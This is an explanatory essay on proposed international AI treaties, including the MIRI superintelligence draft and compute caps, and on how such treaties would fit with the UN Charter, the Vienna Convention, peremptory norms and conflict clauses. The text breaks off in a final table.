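# New international AI treaties, the UN Charter and existing international law

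## The proposed AI treaties and the law they would enter

In an international AI treaty, states accept legal obligations about how their own agencies and the companies on their territory develop and use artificial intelligence. One such treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, protects human rights. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would restrict or halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many of these researchers fear that such a system could escape human control and cause human extinction. No treaty on catastrophic AI risk is in force.

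Any new AI treaty would join thousands of existing agreements. The states most likely to sign one already have obligations under trade agreements, arms-control treaties and the Charter of the United Nations. International law has no parliament that could repeal old rules, so when two obligations conflict, governments and judges rely on general rules about treaties. Those rules start from the principle that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

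### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates legal obligations under international law. This definition comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the Vienna Convention), which a diplomatic conference adopted in 1969 and which sets the rules for making, interpreting, ranking and ending treaties. States have called their treaties conventions, protocols, pacts and charters, and calling a proposed AI treaty an "agreement" would not make it less binding. A summit declaration usually binds nobody, because the governments that issue it do not intend to create legal duties.

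States usually join a large treaty in two steps. A representative first signs the text. The state then ratifies it by completing whatever approval its constitution requires and depositing a formal document, often with the UN Secretary-General. In the United States, the traditional route requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign in time can accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty takes effect only when the conditions in its final clauses are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications. States that have ratified or acceded are parties. All others are non-parties, and a treaty alone cannot impose duties on them.

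Signing a treaty without ratifying it has a smaller effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a cap on AI training and then rushed through an enormous training run before ratifying would invite the complaint that it had breached this duty.

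Parties must perform a treaty in good faith, and they cannot excuse a breach by citing their own domestic law. When joining, a state may enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. A treaty capping AI training would probably have to forbid reservations, since an exemption for one country's military laboratories would make the cap ineffective. A party may withdraw on the terms the treaty provides. If it provides none, the Vienna Convention generally allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

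Customary law binds states without any treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law. A practice that states regard as mere courtesy does not create a rule, however regular it is. Customary rules bind almost every state, including those that never expressed a view, though a state that persistently objected while a rule was forming can be exempt from it. The customary rules that matter most for AI treaties are old, general ones, including the ban on force and the duty of non-interference, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other may decide freely. A few rules, including the ban on aggression, are peremptory norms, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void.

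Custom also matters because the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention. It signed in 1970, and the State Department accepts many of the convention's provisions as customary law. China joined in 1997. Most of the same rules would therefore apply to an AI treaty between the two countries, but as custom, which leaves American lawyers some room to argue that a particular article never became custom and does not bind their government.

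The Charter of the United Nations founded the UN in 1945 and binds all 193 member states. Six of its provisions bear directly on AI treaties. Article 2(1) establishes sovereign equality, the principle that all states have equal legal standing. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through Security Council enforcement measures. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for international peace. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other international agreement.

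### Measuring AI in a legal text

Drafters of a treaty against dangerous AI need a limit that inspectors can check, and most have chosen a limit on computation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training a large AI model takes a very large number of them, and a developer can estimate the total before starting.

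Drafters count the computation used in training as a stand-in for what a system can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and the specialised chips that supply the computation are expensive and come from few factories.

FLOP measure an amount of computation. Treaty drafters also need a measure of speed to decide which computers to watch. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip sold for AI. It equals about 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format and can be applied to any hardware. Hardware rated at 16 H100-equivalents, running at full speed, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

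### The MIRI draft

Those figures come from the most detailed public proposal, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They offer this text (the MIRI draft) as an illustration for governments to negotiate over, and call many of its numbers best guesses.

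Each party would agree not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model would be illegal. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a party would have to report the run in advance, give access to code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. People could keep using existing models, but further training of those models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

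The ban would immediately restrict training at a scale developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit at that time. They set the limit low because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, which they estimate falls to a third of its previous level each year.

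The treaty would support its training limits with controls on hardware. Within 120 days of its entry into force, parties would have to move every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Such a cluster cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover any serious data centre but almost no private individuals. Governments would register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. In the United States, where the rule would heavily affect private property, Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take the chips by eminent domain and pay compensation. If an American court blocked the seizure, the United States would still be bound by its obligations to the other parties.

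According to MIRI's *Summary*, the remaining articles would require parties to monitor the factories that make AI chips, restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier, and accept short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspect sites. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice, and during that year the treaty's institutions could take steps to ensure that the party lacked the means to pursue superintelligence. The draft also envisions Protective Actions against those developing superintelligence, up to and including cyber and military operations.

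An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the arrangement by consensus. A technical body under the Council would propose changes to the thresholds, and its Director-General could change them immediately if delay posed a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A state that ratified the treaty would therefore also be accepting later limits that were not in its text. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, provides a precedent because its parties can tighten controls on listed substances by a vote that binds the outvoted minority.

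For legal purposes, the MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could confirm that a machine meets this definition before it is too late. The draft therefore presumes that unauthorised development exceeding the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so the parties do not need to argue about a developer's motives. But the treaty's gravest accusation then depends on a number that its drafters describe as a guess, and a state accused of attempting to create superintelligence might only have trained a large model without permission.

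### Other proposals for restricting advanced AI

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), co-written with Akash Wasil, is shorter than the MIRI draft and preceded it by two years. It also sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, states would regulate developers through safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. They would report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council and negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which the treaty itself would not establish.

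This treaty's ban covers possession and use as well as development, so on its terms it would reach models that people already rely on. Any two ratifications would bring it into force, even if neither state had an AI industry. However, its definition of FLOP leaves a gap. Miotti defines them as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models in formats of 16 bits or fewer, so a government looking for a way around the cap could argue that such operations do not count. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting operations in whatever format the developer used, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

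Both texts start from prohibition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a less restrictive Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow development by default. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine models above it during development. If an institute judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state party would have to ensure that the developer paused. Companies above the threshold would also undergo audits of their security and management, and cloud providers would have to know who their customers are and report how much computation they use. The proposal does not specify the threshold. For comparison, the paper cites the European Union's AI Act, which sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI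 ceiling.

The choice between a ban and a conditional pause depends largely on whether tests can show that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues concede that current tests cannot, and quote the British institute's statement that its evaluations do not certify safety. They would still build on such tests, alongside audits and written safety cases, and expect the science to improve. Scher and colleagues consider this too dangerous, since a treaty that reacts to warning signs may react only after somebody has trained the fatal model. The choice also affects how a breach could be proved. A compute ban sets a fixed limit, and outsiders can show that a state exceeded it. A conditional duty depends on expert judgement, and in many cases the experts would work for the government whose companies they were judging.

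Other researchers would begin with a looser structure. A framework convention is a treaty that states use to agree on goals, institutions and broad duties, leaving the details to later agreements called protocols. The UN's 1992 climate convention works this way. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, propose a convention on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. The first protocol would deal with safety and could sort AI into four tiers:

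- low-risk AI, with no internationally coordinated regulation
- higher-risk AI, which developers could build only under licence and to common safety standards
- very high-risk AI, which only a joint international laboratory could develop and run
- AI posing an extreme risk to humanity, which nobody could develop until adequate safety measures existed.

A core group of states could adopt the protocol first. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to eventually apply to every country, so that none can impose unacceptable risks on the rest.

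This design is weak at the second step, because a protocol is a separate treaty and a state can join the convention but decline the protocol. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the binding emission targets. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recognise that a framework convention on AI could prove as ineffective as many earlier ones. They recommend a hybrid that is broad in scope but has firm obligations and working institutions from the start on issues where states already agree. It is doubtful that this would help against superintelligence for now, because states do not yet agree on a limit on training.

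### The Council of Europe convention

Unlike the proposed treaties, the AI treaty that governments have signed would require parties to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened this Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The organisation describes the text as technology-neutral and states that it "does not regulate technology".

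The convention sets no compute threshold and requires no chip inspections. Article 3 exempts activities that protect national security interests and most research on systems not yet available for use. Training a frontier model, the stage the MIRI draft would regulate, generally falls under the research exemption. Parties also have some choice over how they deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while the EU will rely on its AI Act.

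The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but this does not count toward the three because the EU is not a member state. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, and only the EU had ratified. The signatories included the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. The convention takes effect only after a three-month waiting period following the fifth ratification, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027.

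Lengthy approval procedures at home explain part of the delay. Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) also reports a less flattering explanation from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal, and signatories can get credit for supporting it without changing their laws. If governments are this slow over a flexible text about rights they already say they support, they would presumably take longer over a treaty that required them to submit their largest data centres to inspection, unless a crisis pushed them to act faster.

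### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China, the two governments at the centre of the MIRI draft, have started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that he gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

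Under international law, an agreement can be binding without being written. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but it does not affect any legal force a spoken one may have. A spoken commitment must be definite, and the parties must intend it to be legally binding. The public accounts of Shenzhen describe only a shared attitude, which is not enough to bind either country.

Britain is seeking agreement among a wider group of states. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Compact" has no fixed legal meaning. States could write the Manchester text as a treaty, but the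 announcement does not commit them to do so. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, for example, is a political document that no state ratified. China has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

If any of these efforts produced a binding limit on AI development, governments would face three legal questions. The first is which rule prevails when the new treaty conflicts with an older obligation. The second is what the treaty can lawfully require of the states that join it, including those that must admit foreign inspectors but have no seat on the council that sends them. The third is what its parties can lawfully do to a state that never joined and keeps building what they have agreed to ban.

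## How the Charter prevails over other treaties

If an AI treaty required a state to do something that the Charter forbids, the state would have to follow the Charter. Under Article 103, UN members' Charter obligations "shall prevail" over those under "any other international agreement". This holds whichever treaty is newer or more detailed, and however many states have joined the AI treaty. A clause giving the AI treaty priority over all other agreements would not alter this, because the clause would be part of an "other international agreement". States could change the ranking only by amending the Charter, which requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

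### What Article 103 covers

The rule applies to UN members, which include nearly every state. The European Union is not a member, although it can join treaties in its own right. But its 27 member states all belong to the UN, and each must put the Charter first.

Article 103 gives priority to obligations under the Charter. The Charter does not require any state to build AI, so a government can obey both the Charter and a cap on training. Arms-control treaties are compatible with the Charter for the same reason, since their parties give up weapons that the Charter allows but does not require them to keep. Most of the MIRI draft's requirements, including chip registers, inspections and training limits, are also compatible with the Charter. The clearest exception is Protective Actions, which could include a military attack on another state and so may breach Article 2(4).

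The Charter's text obliges members to settle their disputes peacefully, refrain from force, and give no assistance to a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action. Other Charter obligations come from UN bodies with power to bind members. In 2006, a study group of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, concluded that Article 103 extends to binding decisions of UN organs such as the Security Council. The General Assembly mostly makes recommendations. If it urged rich countries to share AI chips with poor ones, an export ban in an AI treaty would still apply in full. *Article 103 of the United Nations Charter* considers whether the rule also covers obligations in certain Assembly resolutions, and notes that courts and scholars have discussed it only in connection with Council decisions.

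When a Charter obligation prevails, the conflicting rule becomes inapplicable only "to the extent of such conflict", according to the International Law Commission's study group. The rest of the treaty continues to bind its parties, and the displaced obligation applies again once the conflict ends. Lawyers generally accept that a state which follows the Charter in a conflict does not owe compensation for failing to perform the other treaty. The study group also recommended that judges and governments first try to read the lower-ranking rule consistently with the higher one. Article 103 is needed only if that fails.

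### How a Security Council decision gains priority

The Charter's articles are general and rarely change. The Security Council can create new and very specific duties within days, so its decisions are more likely than the articles to conflict with an AI treaty.

To impose binding duties on UN members, the Security Council normally first finds under Article 39 that a situation threatens or breaches the peace. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as a trade embargo. The decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Because Article 25 obliges members to carry out these decisions, any new duty the Council creates is a duty under the Charter, and Article 103 ranks it above members' other agreements.

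The leading case arose from the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988. An American grand jury indicted two Libyans in November 1991, and the United States and Britain demanded that Libya surrender them. Libya refused, relying on the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aviation. The convention requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to either extradite the person or refer the case to its own prosecutors. Libyan law barred the extradition of Libyan nationals, and Libya said it had already begun its own inquiry. In March 1992 it sued both countries at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, and asked for interim orders to stop them from coercing it.

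In Resolution 731 of January 1992, the Council had only urged Libya to cooperate. On 31 March, three days after the court finished its hearings, the Council adopted Resolution 748. It found that Libya's failure to respond threatened international peace, "decided" that Libya must comply, and ordered sanctions. The UN Security Council (1992) called on all states to act on the resolution despite any rights or obligations under international agreements, or under contracts and licences that predated 15 April. Article 103 mentions only agreements between states or other international bodies, so adding contracts and licences closed a gap that companies might have used.

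Libya argued that the Council had declared a threat to peace as a pretext for avoiding the Montreal Convention. In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the International Court of Justice rejected Libya's request against the United States by eleven votes to five. The judges reasoned that Article 25 required both countries to carry out Council decisions, that this duty appeared to extend to Resolution 748, and that under Article 103 that duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention. Even if Libya was right about what the convention allowed, it could no longer rely on the convention to resist surrendering the suspects.

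In this interim order, the court expressly declined to settle the legal effect of Resolution 748. It never had to settle it, because the parties ended the cases by agreement in 2003. The order also leaves unclear whether judges can overrule the Council when it exceeds its powers. The American international lawyer Thomas Franck thought the majority had claimed this power, "if rather softly", by finding the Council's decision binding. That reading is possible, but the court wrote so little on the point that a government resisting a Council decision could not safely rely on it.

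### How European courts have limited the rule

Later cases have mostly concerned people whom governments detained, or whose money they froze, in the name of the Security Council. European judges have asked whether the Council had ordered what the government did, without denying that the Charter ranks first.

British forces in Iraq held Hilal Al-Jedda for more than three years without charge. Britain told the European Court of Human Rights that Security Council Resolution 1546 (2004) had obliged it to detain him, and that this obligation overrode the European Convention on Human Rights through Article 103. In *Case of Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the court found that Britain had violated his right to liberty. The judges presumed that the Security Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it makes this clear. Resolution 1546 allowed the multinational force to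 intern people but did not require it to do so. Britain could therefore have obeyed both the resolution and the Convention, so Article 103 did not apply.

The Council left states much less choice in the next case. Resolution 1483 of 2003 required them to freeze "without delay" the assets of people and companies linked to Saddam Hussein's government. Switzerland froze the assets of Khalaf Al-Dulimi, an Iraqi, and of a Panamanian company. When they challenged the freeze, the Swiss Federal Court checked only that their names were on the UN list, as European Sanctions reported in *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016). Switzerland argued that Article 103 left it no alternative.

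In *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair trial. Nothing in the Security Council resolution expressly stopped Swiss judges from checking whether a listing was arbitrary, so the court held that Switzerland could have frozen the money and still allowed that check. The court therefore did not have to decide which duty would prevail in a direct conflict. Its reading is strained because the resolution ordered states to freeze assets immediately, and a national court that found a listing arbitrary would presumably have to release the money and disobey the Council.

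The European Union's highest court took a different approach. The Council of the EU had adopted a regulation to carry out UN Security Council sanctions against suspected supporters of al-Qaeda. The regulation froze the funds of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and of the Al Barakaat foundation. In *The Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008), the European Court of Justice announced that it could review EU measures that give effect to Security Council resolutions. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat because they had received no proper chance to answer the case against them.

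In *Kadi v Council and Commission (Common Foreign and Security Policy)*, the judges accepted that Charter obligations have primacy "at the level of international law". But they reviewed the regulation as an act of EU law, which had to respect the EU's fundamental rights, and annulled it. The annulment created a difficulty for the EU's member states, because Article 25 of the Charter still required them to freeze the money. The court reduced the problem by keeping the regulation in effect for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

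These rulings would matter if the Council used sanctions to support an AI treaty. For example, it might order states to seize chips from a list of companies. A European government could not assume that Article 103 would protect it if those companies sued. Unless the Council had expressly excluded it, the government would probably have to give the companies a way to show that they were listed by mistake. Even with an express exclusion, EU courts might still annul an EU regulation under *Kadi*.

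### Two unsettled questions

The first concerns Security Council resolutions that permit states to act without ordering them to. Read literally, Article 103 gives such permission no priority, because it covers only obligations, and a state that may do something has no obligation to do it. In December 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a broader view in *Regina (Al-Jedda) v. Secretary of State for Defence*, the domestic stage of the Al-Jedda case. It held that Article 103 covered the detention that the Council had authorised.

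A dissent in Strasbourg, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, repeats the main argument of Lord Bingham, one of the British judges. The drafters of the Charter expected members to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no member ever did. The Council therefore cannot order military operations, only authorise willing states to carry them out. If treaties could block those states, the Council would lose its main means of using force. This argument is good for military operations but much weaker for economic measures, which the Council can order and often does. If the Council merely authorised states to ship AI chips to a country, there would be little reason to read Article 103 more broadly than its text, and an export ban in an AI treaty would probably still apply.

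The other open question is whether Charter obligations override customary law. Article 103 refers only to agreements, but the International Law Commission's study group concluded that Charter obligations may also prevail over inconsistent custom, citing the Charter's constitutional character and the established practice of states and UN organs. Suppose the Council ordered navies to search foreign ships on the high seas for smuggled AI chips. Under customary law, a ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. If that rule took priority over the Council's order, smugglers could avoid inspection by registering their ships in a state that refused to cooperate.

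Even without Article 103, the Security Council's decisions would take priority over ordinary customary law among UN members, because states can generally agree among themselves to depart from customary rules, and by joining the UN they agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Neither Article 103 nor this agreement allows the Council to override a peremptory norm.

### Why a conflict with a peremptory norm is more serious

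The Charter prevails over a conflicting treaty obligation, but a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void from the outset if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void and terminates when a new peremptory norm emerges that conflicts with it. A treaty void from the outset has no legal force, even between states that still want to perform it, and a later change in circumstances does not make it valid. All of its provisions are void, including those that do not conflict with the norm.

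Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties because UN members agreed to Article 103, whereas a norm becomes peremptory when states as a whole accept that no exceptions to it are possible. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) explains that this requires a very large and representative majority of states, though not all of them. A state cannot escape a peremptory norm by having objected to it from the start, as it sometimes can with ordinary custom. If a treaty is void because it conflicts with such a norm, the states that concluded it must undo, as far as possible, the consequences of anything they did in reliance on the conflicting provision.

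An annex to these conclusions lists eight norms that the Commission had previously called peremptory, including the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. The most relevant to AI treaties is the "prohibition of aggression". Article 2(4) of the Charter is broader, because it also covers threats and smaller military operations, many of which would not amount to aggression. Judging by the list alone, a treaty clause requiring parties to sabotage one foreign data centre might conflict with Article 2(4) but not with a listed peremptory norm. Article 103 would then override the clause and leave the rest of the treaty in force. A clause requiring an unprovoked bombing campaign could conflict with the ban on aggression and make the whole treaty void. However, the list is not exhaustive, and many lawyers regard the entire ban on force as peremptory.

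Governments have been cautious about the 2022 conclusions, which are not binding. A draft UN General Assembly resolution (2023) only took note of them and of the range of comments from governments. One disputed passage, conclusion 16, concerns the Council. It provides that a binding decision of an international organisation creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm. In debate at the United Nations, one delegation worried about how this would affect such organisations' future decisions.

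The Commission's earlier study group found a conflict between a Security Council resolution and a peremptory norm "difficult to contemplate", partly because the Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. But Judge Elihu Lauterpacht had already raised the possibility in 1993, in Bosnia's genocide case at the International Court of Justice. He suggested that the Council's arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia might be making UN members unwilling supporters of genocide, because it left Bosnia less able to defend itself. He wrote that Article 103 could not give a Council resolution priority over a peremptory norm. The full court did not decide the point.

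### An example: chips for a relief operation

Suppose that an AI treaty forbids its parties to export AI chips to state X, which has refused inspections. All the parties belong to the UN, and so does X. A year later an epidemic spreads through X and into its neighbours. The Council finds a threat to international peace, as it did during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014, and adopts a resolution to help X obtain computing for the relief effort. The effect on the treaty depends on what the Council writes:

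| What the Council does | Charter obligation to supply X | Effect on the export ban |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends help | No | Still applies in full |
| Authorises members to send chips | No, though some lawyers would give the authorisation priority anyway | Probably still applies in full |
| Orders members to supply computing by any suitable means | Yes | Still applies if remote access to computers abroad is enough |
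| Orders members to deliver chips to X | Yes | Does not apply to the chips the order requires |

In the third case, a government can supply computing by letting relief workers in X use a data centre elsewhere over the internet. If the AI treaty bans only chip exports, the government can obey both instruments, and there is no conflict for Article 103 to resolve. A conflict arises if the treaty also bans remote access, or if X's internet connections have failed and the relief workers need chips on site.

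In that situation, each party the Council has ordered to supply X must do so. It cannot refuse by citing the AI treaty or the domestic export controls it adopted to carry out that treaty. The other parties cannot lawfully punish it for the shipment. Under Article 48 of the Charter, members must also carry out Council decisions through the international agencies they belong to, so they could not use the AI treaty's governing body to obstruct the delivery. Article 48 also allows the Council to assign a task to only some members. If it ordered only Japan and the Netherlands to supply X, the other parties would still have to observe the export ban.

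The treaty would remain in force. If the relief operation needed 400 chips, sending 500 would still breach the ban. An exporter would have to register the shipment if the treaty required this, since registration would not prevent delivery. The exporter could ignore a two-week notice period only if the Council's order left no time for it. The limits on the parties' own training would still apply. Once the operation no longer needed new chips, the export ban would apply in full again, without a vote or new ratification.

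Getting the chips back would be harder. X never joined the AI treaty, so the treaty alone could not require X to return them or forbid X to train a model on them. The Council could impose both conditions in its resolution, and X would have to obey them under Article 25. The treaty's supporters would therefore need to get those conditions into the resolution before the vote. If the United States and China were parties, as planned in the MIRI draft, either could veto a resolution that lacked the conditions, but smaller parties would have no veto.

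## What "without prejudice" clauses say

Article 103 gives the Charter priority over an AI treaty, but most other agreements that could conflict with it have no special rank. A sale of chip-making equipment could create such a conflict. Scher and colleagues note that in 2025 the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Under the MIRI draft, ASML could not ship such a machine to South Korea without the approval of every member of the Executive Council, even if the Netherlands and South Korea were both parties. If the United States or China refused, the Dutch government would have to block the sale. But the Netherlands and South Korea both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members to ban exports to each other. Unless an exception applied, such as the one for essential security interests,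 the Dutch government could not comply with both treaties.

Drafters write conflict clauses so that governments know in advance which treaty to follow. Governments often bargain over the wording. A trade ministry may oppose a new treaty until the text confirms that existing market access is safe, while the treaty's supporters want to be sure that nobody can use an older agreement to avoid it. If neither side gives in, they may choose wording that each can present at home as a success, and leave judges to decide which treaty prevails.

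### The rule in Article 30(2)

In law, "without prejudice to" means that one rule leaves another unchanged. The Vienna Convention, which entered into force on 27 January 1980, uses the phrase in Article 4. That article limits the convention to treaties that states conclude after it enters into force for them, "without prejudice" to rules that bind states independently of the convention. Customary rules on treaties therefore still govern older agreements, including the Charter.

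Under Article 30(2) of the convention, if a treaty specifies that it is "subject to" an earlier or later treaty, or that it is "not to be considered as incompatible with" that treaty, the other treaty prevails. WTO rules would therefore prevail over an AI treaty that was subject to them, even though the AI treaty was newer and dealt with chips in more detail, but only where the two conflicted. The Netherlands would have to allow the sale to South Korea, but it would still have to give any notice of the shipment that the AI treaty required.

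Article 30(2) covers only clauses that subordinate one treaty to another. A treaty can also include a clause that gives it priority over other treaties. Such a clause applies between the states that accepted it, since states can generally agree to change their obligations to one another, but it cannot take rights away from a state that never agreed. For example, Article 311(1) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) gives the convention priority over four sea treaties from 1958 "as between States Parties". The United States joined the 1958 treaties but not the 1982 convention, so this clause did not end its rights under the 1958 treaties.

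### How the wordings differ

Several common wordings look alike but have different effects.

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO, defers fully to the Charter. Article 7 provides that the treaty "does not affect" the "rights and obligations under the Charter" of parties that belong to the UN. The clause is limited to UN members because two of NATO's founders, Italy and Portugal, did not join the UN until 1955. Article 103 of the Charter would protect members' obligations anyway, but it does not mention rights, such as the right of self-defence, which Article 7 also protects. Article 7 also preserves the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace. WTO rules contain a narrower clause, which lets members restrict trade to carry out their Charter obligations on international peace and security. The Netherlands could use that clause if the Council ordered an embargo on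 chip-making machines, but not if only an AI treaty required one, because duties under such a treaty are not Charter duties.

Other treaties defer only to agreements that are compatible with them. Article 311(2) of the law of the sea convention preserves rights and obligations under "other agreements compatible with this Convention", provided that these do not affect what other parties may or must do under it. Article 18 of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons similarly preserves obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". It therefore protects only obligations that needed no protection, because they did not conflict with the treaty. A party that had earlier promised to host an ally's nuclear weapons could not rely on that promise against the other parties, because the ban forbids hosting them.

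Article 18 became controversial because critics argued that it placed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, below the new ban. Supporters answered that the NPT does not require any state to do what the ban forbids, so neither treaty has to override the other. The supporters have the better argument about the duties in the two texts. But the clause protects the NPT only where it is consistent with the ban, and governments that regard the NPT as the foundation of nuclear order had reason to dislike that condition.

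A treaty can also make its deference to existing agreements depend on harm. Article 22 of the Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) leaves existing agreements unaffected unless exercising rights or performing obligations under them would cause "a serious damage or threat to biological diversity". An AI treaty could make a similar exception for catastrophic risk. The parties would then have to agree on whether a particular shipment or training run was dangerous, and a fixed compute limit is meant to avoid that argument.

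The preamble to the Cartagena Protocol (2000), a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, contains two opposing statements that were included as a compromise. Large crop exporters, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, wanted a clause protecting their WTO rights. The European Union and many developing countries did not want trade law to override the new safety rules. One paragraph of the preamble says the protocol must not be read as implying "a change in the rights and obligations" of parties under existing agreements. The next says this is "not intended to subordinate" the protocol to those agreements.

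A preamble helps judges interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties. Since the second paragraph says the protocol is not subordinate, the first is hard to read as making it "subject to" WTO rules under Article 30(2). Together, the two paragraphs encourage judges to find a reading that lets a state obey both treaties. If no such reading exists, the preamble does not settle which treaty prevails.

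The high seas biodiversity agreement of 2023, in force since January 2026, covers areas where other bodies already regulate fishing, shipping and seabed mining. Article 5 requires parties to interpret and apply the agreement in a way that "does not undermine" these bodies or the relevant legal instruments. This limits how parties use their new powers but does not rank one treaty above another. The text does not define "undermine". On a narrow reading, parties must avoid making existing measures less effective, so they could add a stricter rule to a weak one. On a broad reading, they must stay out of any matter that an existing body has the power to regulate, even if that body has not regulated it. The same article treats the law of the sea convention differently, requiring parties to apply the agreement consistently with it.

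Finally, a treaty can preserve older agreements by name. Article XIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) rules out any interpretation "limiting or detracting from the obligations" that states assumed under the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Geneva Protocol bans the use of poison gas in war, but many states joined it with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances. Because Article XIII preserves the older obligations without mentioning rights, a state cannot use it to revive its claim to retaliate. An AI treaty could likewise preserve existing arms control duties without preserving every freedom that older treaties left open.

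The ASML sale shows how much the choice matters. The table covers a case where the Executive Council has refused approval, no WTO exception applies, and both countries are parties to the AI treaty.

| Wording copied into the AI treaty | Must the Netherlands block the sale? |
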